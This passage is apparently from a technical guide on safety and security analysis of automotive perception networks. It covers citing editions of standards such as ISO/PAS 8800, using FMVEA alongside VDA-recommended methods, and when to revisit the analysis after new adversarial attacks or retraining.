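A safety case should cite the edition of each standard that the team used. Secondary sources misdate some of these documents. Pavlitska and colleagues date ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022 in their comparison of standards but to 2024 in their references. ISO lists a first edition from December 2024 and has already marked it for revision. They also date UL 4600 to 2022, the year of its second edition, but a third followed in 2023. Their statement that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks could mislead, since its Annex D.2 deals with machine learning.

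#### Choosing a method

None of the six standards appears to name FMVEA. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) lists techniques covered by ISO/PAS 8800, including FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA, and says others are possible. A team can therefore use FMVEA, but can't justify it just by citing a standard. The safety case should describe it as an extension of FMEA and explain any changes, such as an added threat mode for scene manipulation.

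VDA's 2025 guidance doesn't list FMVEA either. It describes 15 methods, rates their usefulness in each phase from concept to maintenance, and says that a combination is often best. For a safety-related system, the suggested sequence is:

1. Carry out a design FMEA of the system.
2. If ISO 26262 assigns one of its stricter safety levels (B, C or D on a scale from A to D), add a fault tree and a safety analysis of the software.
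3. At every level, finish with an analysis of dependent failures, to show that parts which are meant to be independent really are.

FMVEA could extend the first step to attacks, but it would not replace the other two steps or the TARA. VDA also says a team has to compensate if its method lacks any of four basic elements, one of which is defining and carrying out countermeasures. FMVEA's eight steps end with a risk number, so the team has to add countermeasures, responsibilities and deadlines.

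### When to reopen the table

Wooderson and colleagues point out that a carmaker has limited time to find weaknesses before production, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as the vehicle is in use. VDA therefore calls the TARA a "living analysis" and wants teams to review it after software updates, architecture changes and new communication interfaces. An FMVEA of perception needs review after the same events, and also when a new attack is published or the network is retrained.

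A new attack does not always require new tests. The team can first compare it with the component and entry-point columns:

- If a row already covers that component and entry point, the team updates the likelihood rating at once and tests the attack on its own network.
- If no row covers it, the team adds one and checks whether similar components have the same gap.
- If the attack depends on something the car doesn't have, such as a different fusion rule, the team records the reason and leaves the ratings alone.

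Having a different network is not reason enough to leave the ratings alone, because of transfer attacks.

After retraining a detector, the team should reopen every row for it, even if its structure and average accuracy stay the same. In Hawkins's example, engineers train many different candidate networks and choose among those that meet the requirements. Two candidates with equal scores could respond quite differently to the same patch. The team also has to recheck any fusion and tracking rows that rely on the old detector's miss rate or its longest run of misses.

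After retraining the network, the team should repeat the old tests to find out whether known attacks still work, and also have somebody design new patches against the retrained network. An old patch may fail only because it was designed for the old network, and an attacker would design another.

Hawkins's engineers began with a network from an autonomous truck and trained it further, which saves time but may carry over the original network's weaknesses. A team that does this should ask for the truck's FMVEA and start by testing the retrained network against the known attacks listed there.

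ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, and another on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. The team should update the FMVEA before reapproval, because the safety case relies on it. Until the team has repeated the tests, any claim that cites an affected row applies only to the old network.

Some owners will not install the update, so cars with the old network may stay on the road for years. The team should keep the old rows, with their own ratings, for as long as those cars are in use. An attack published later may work only on the old version.
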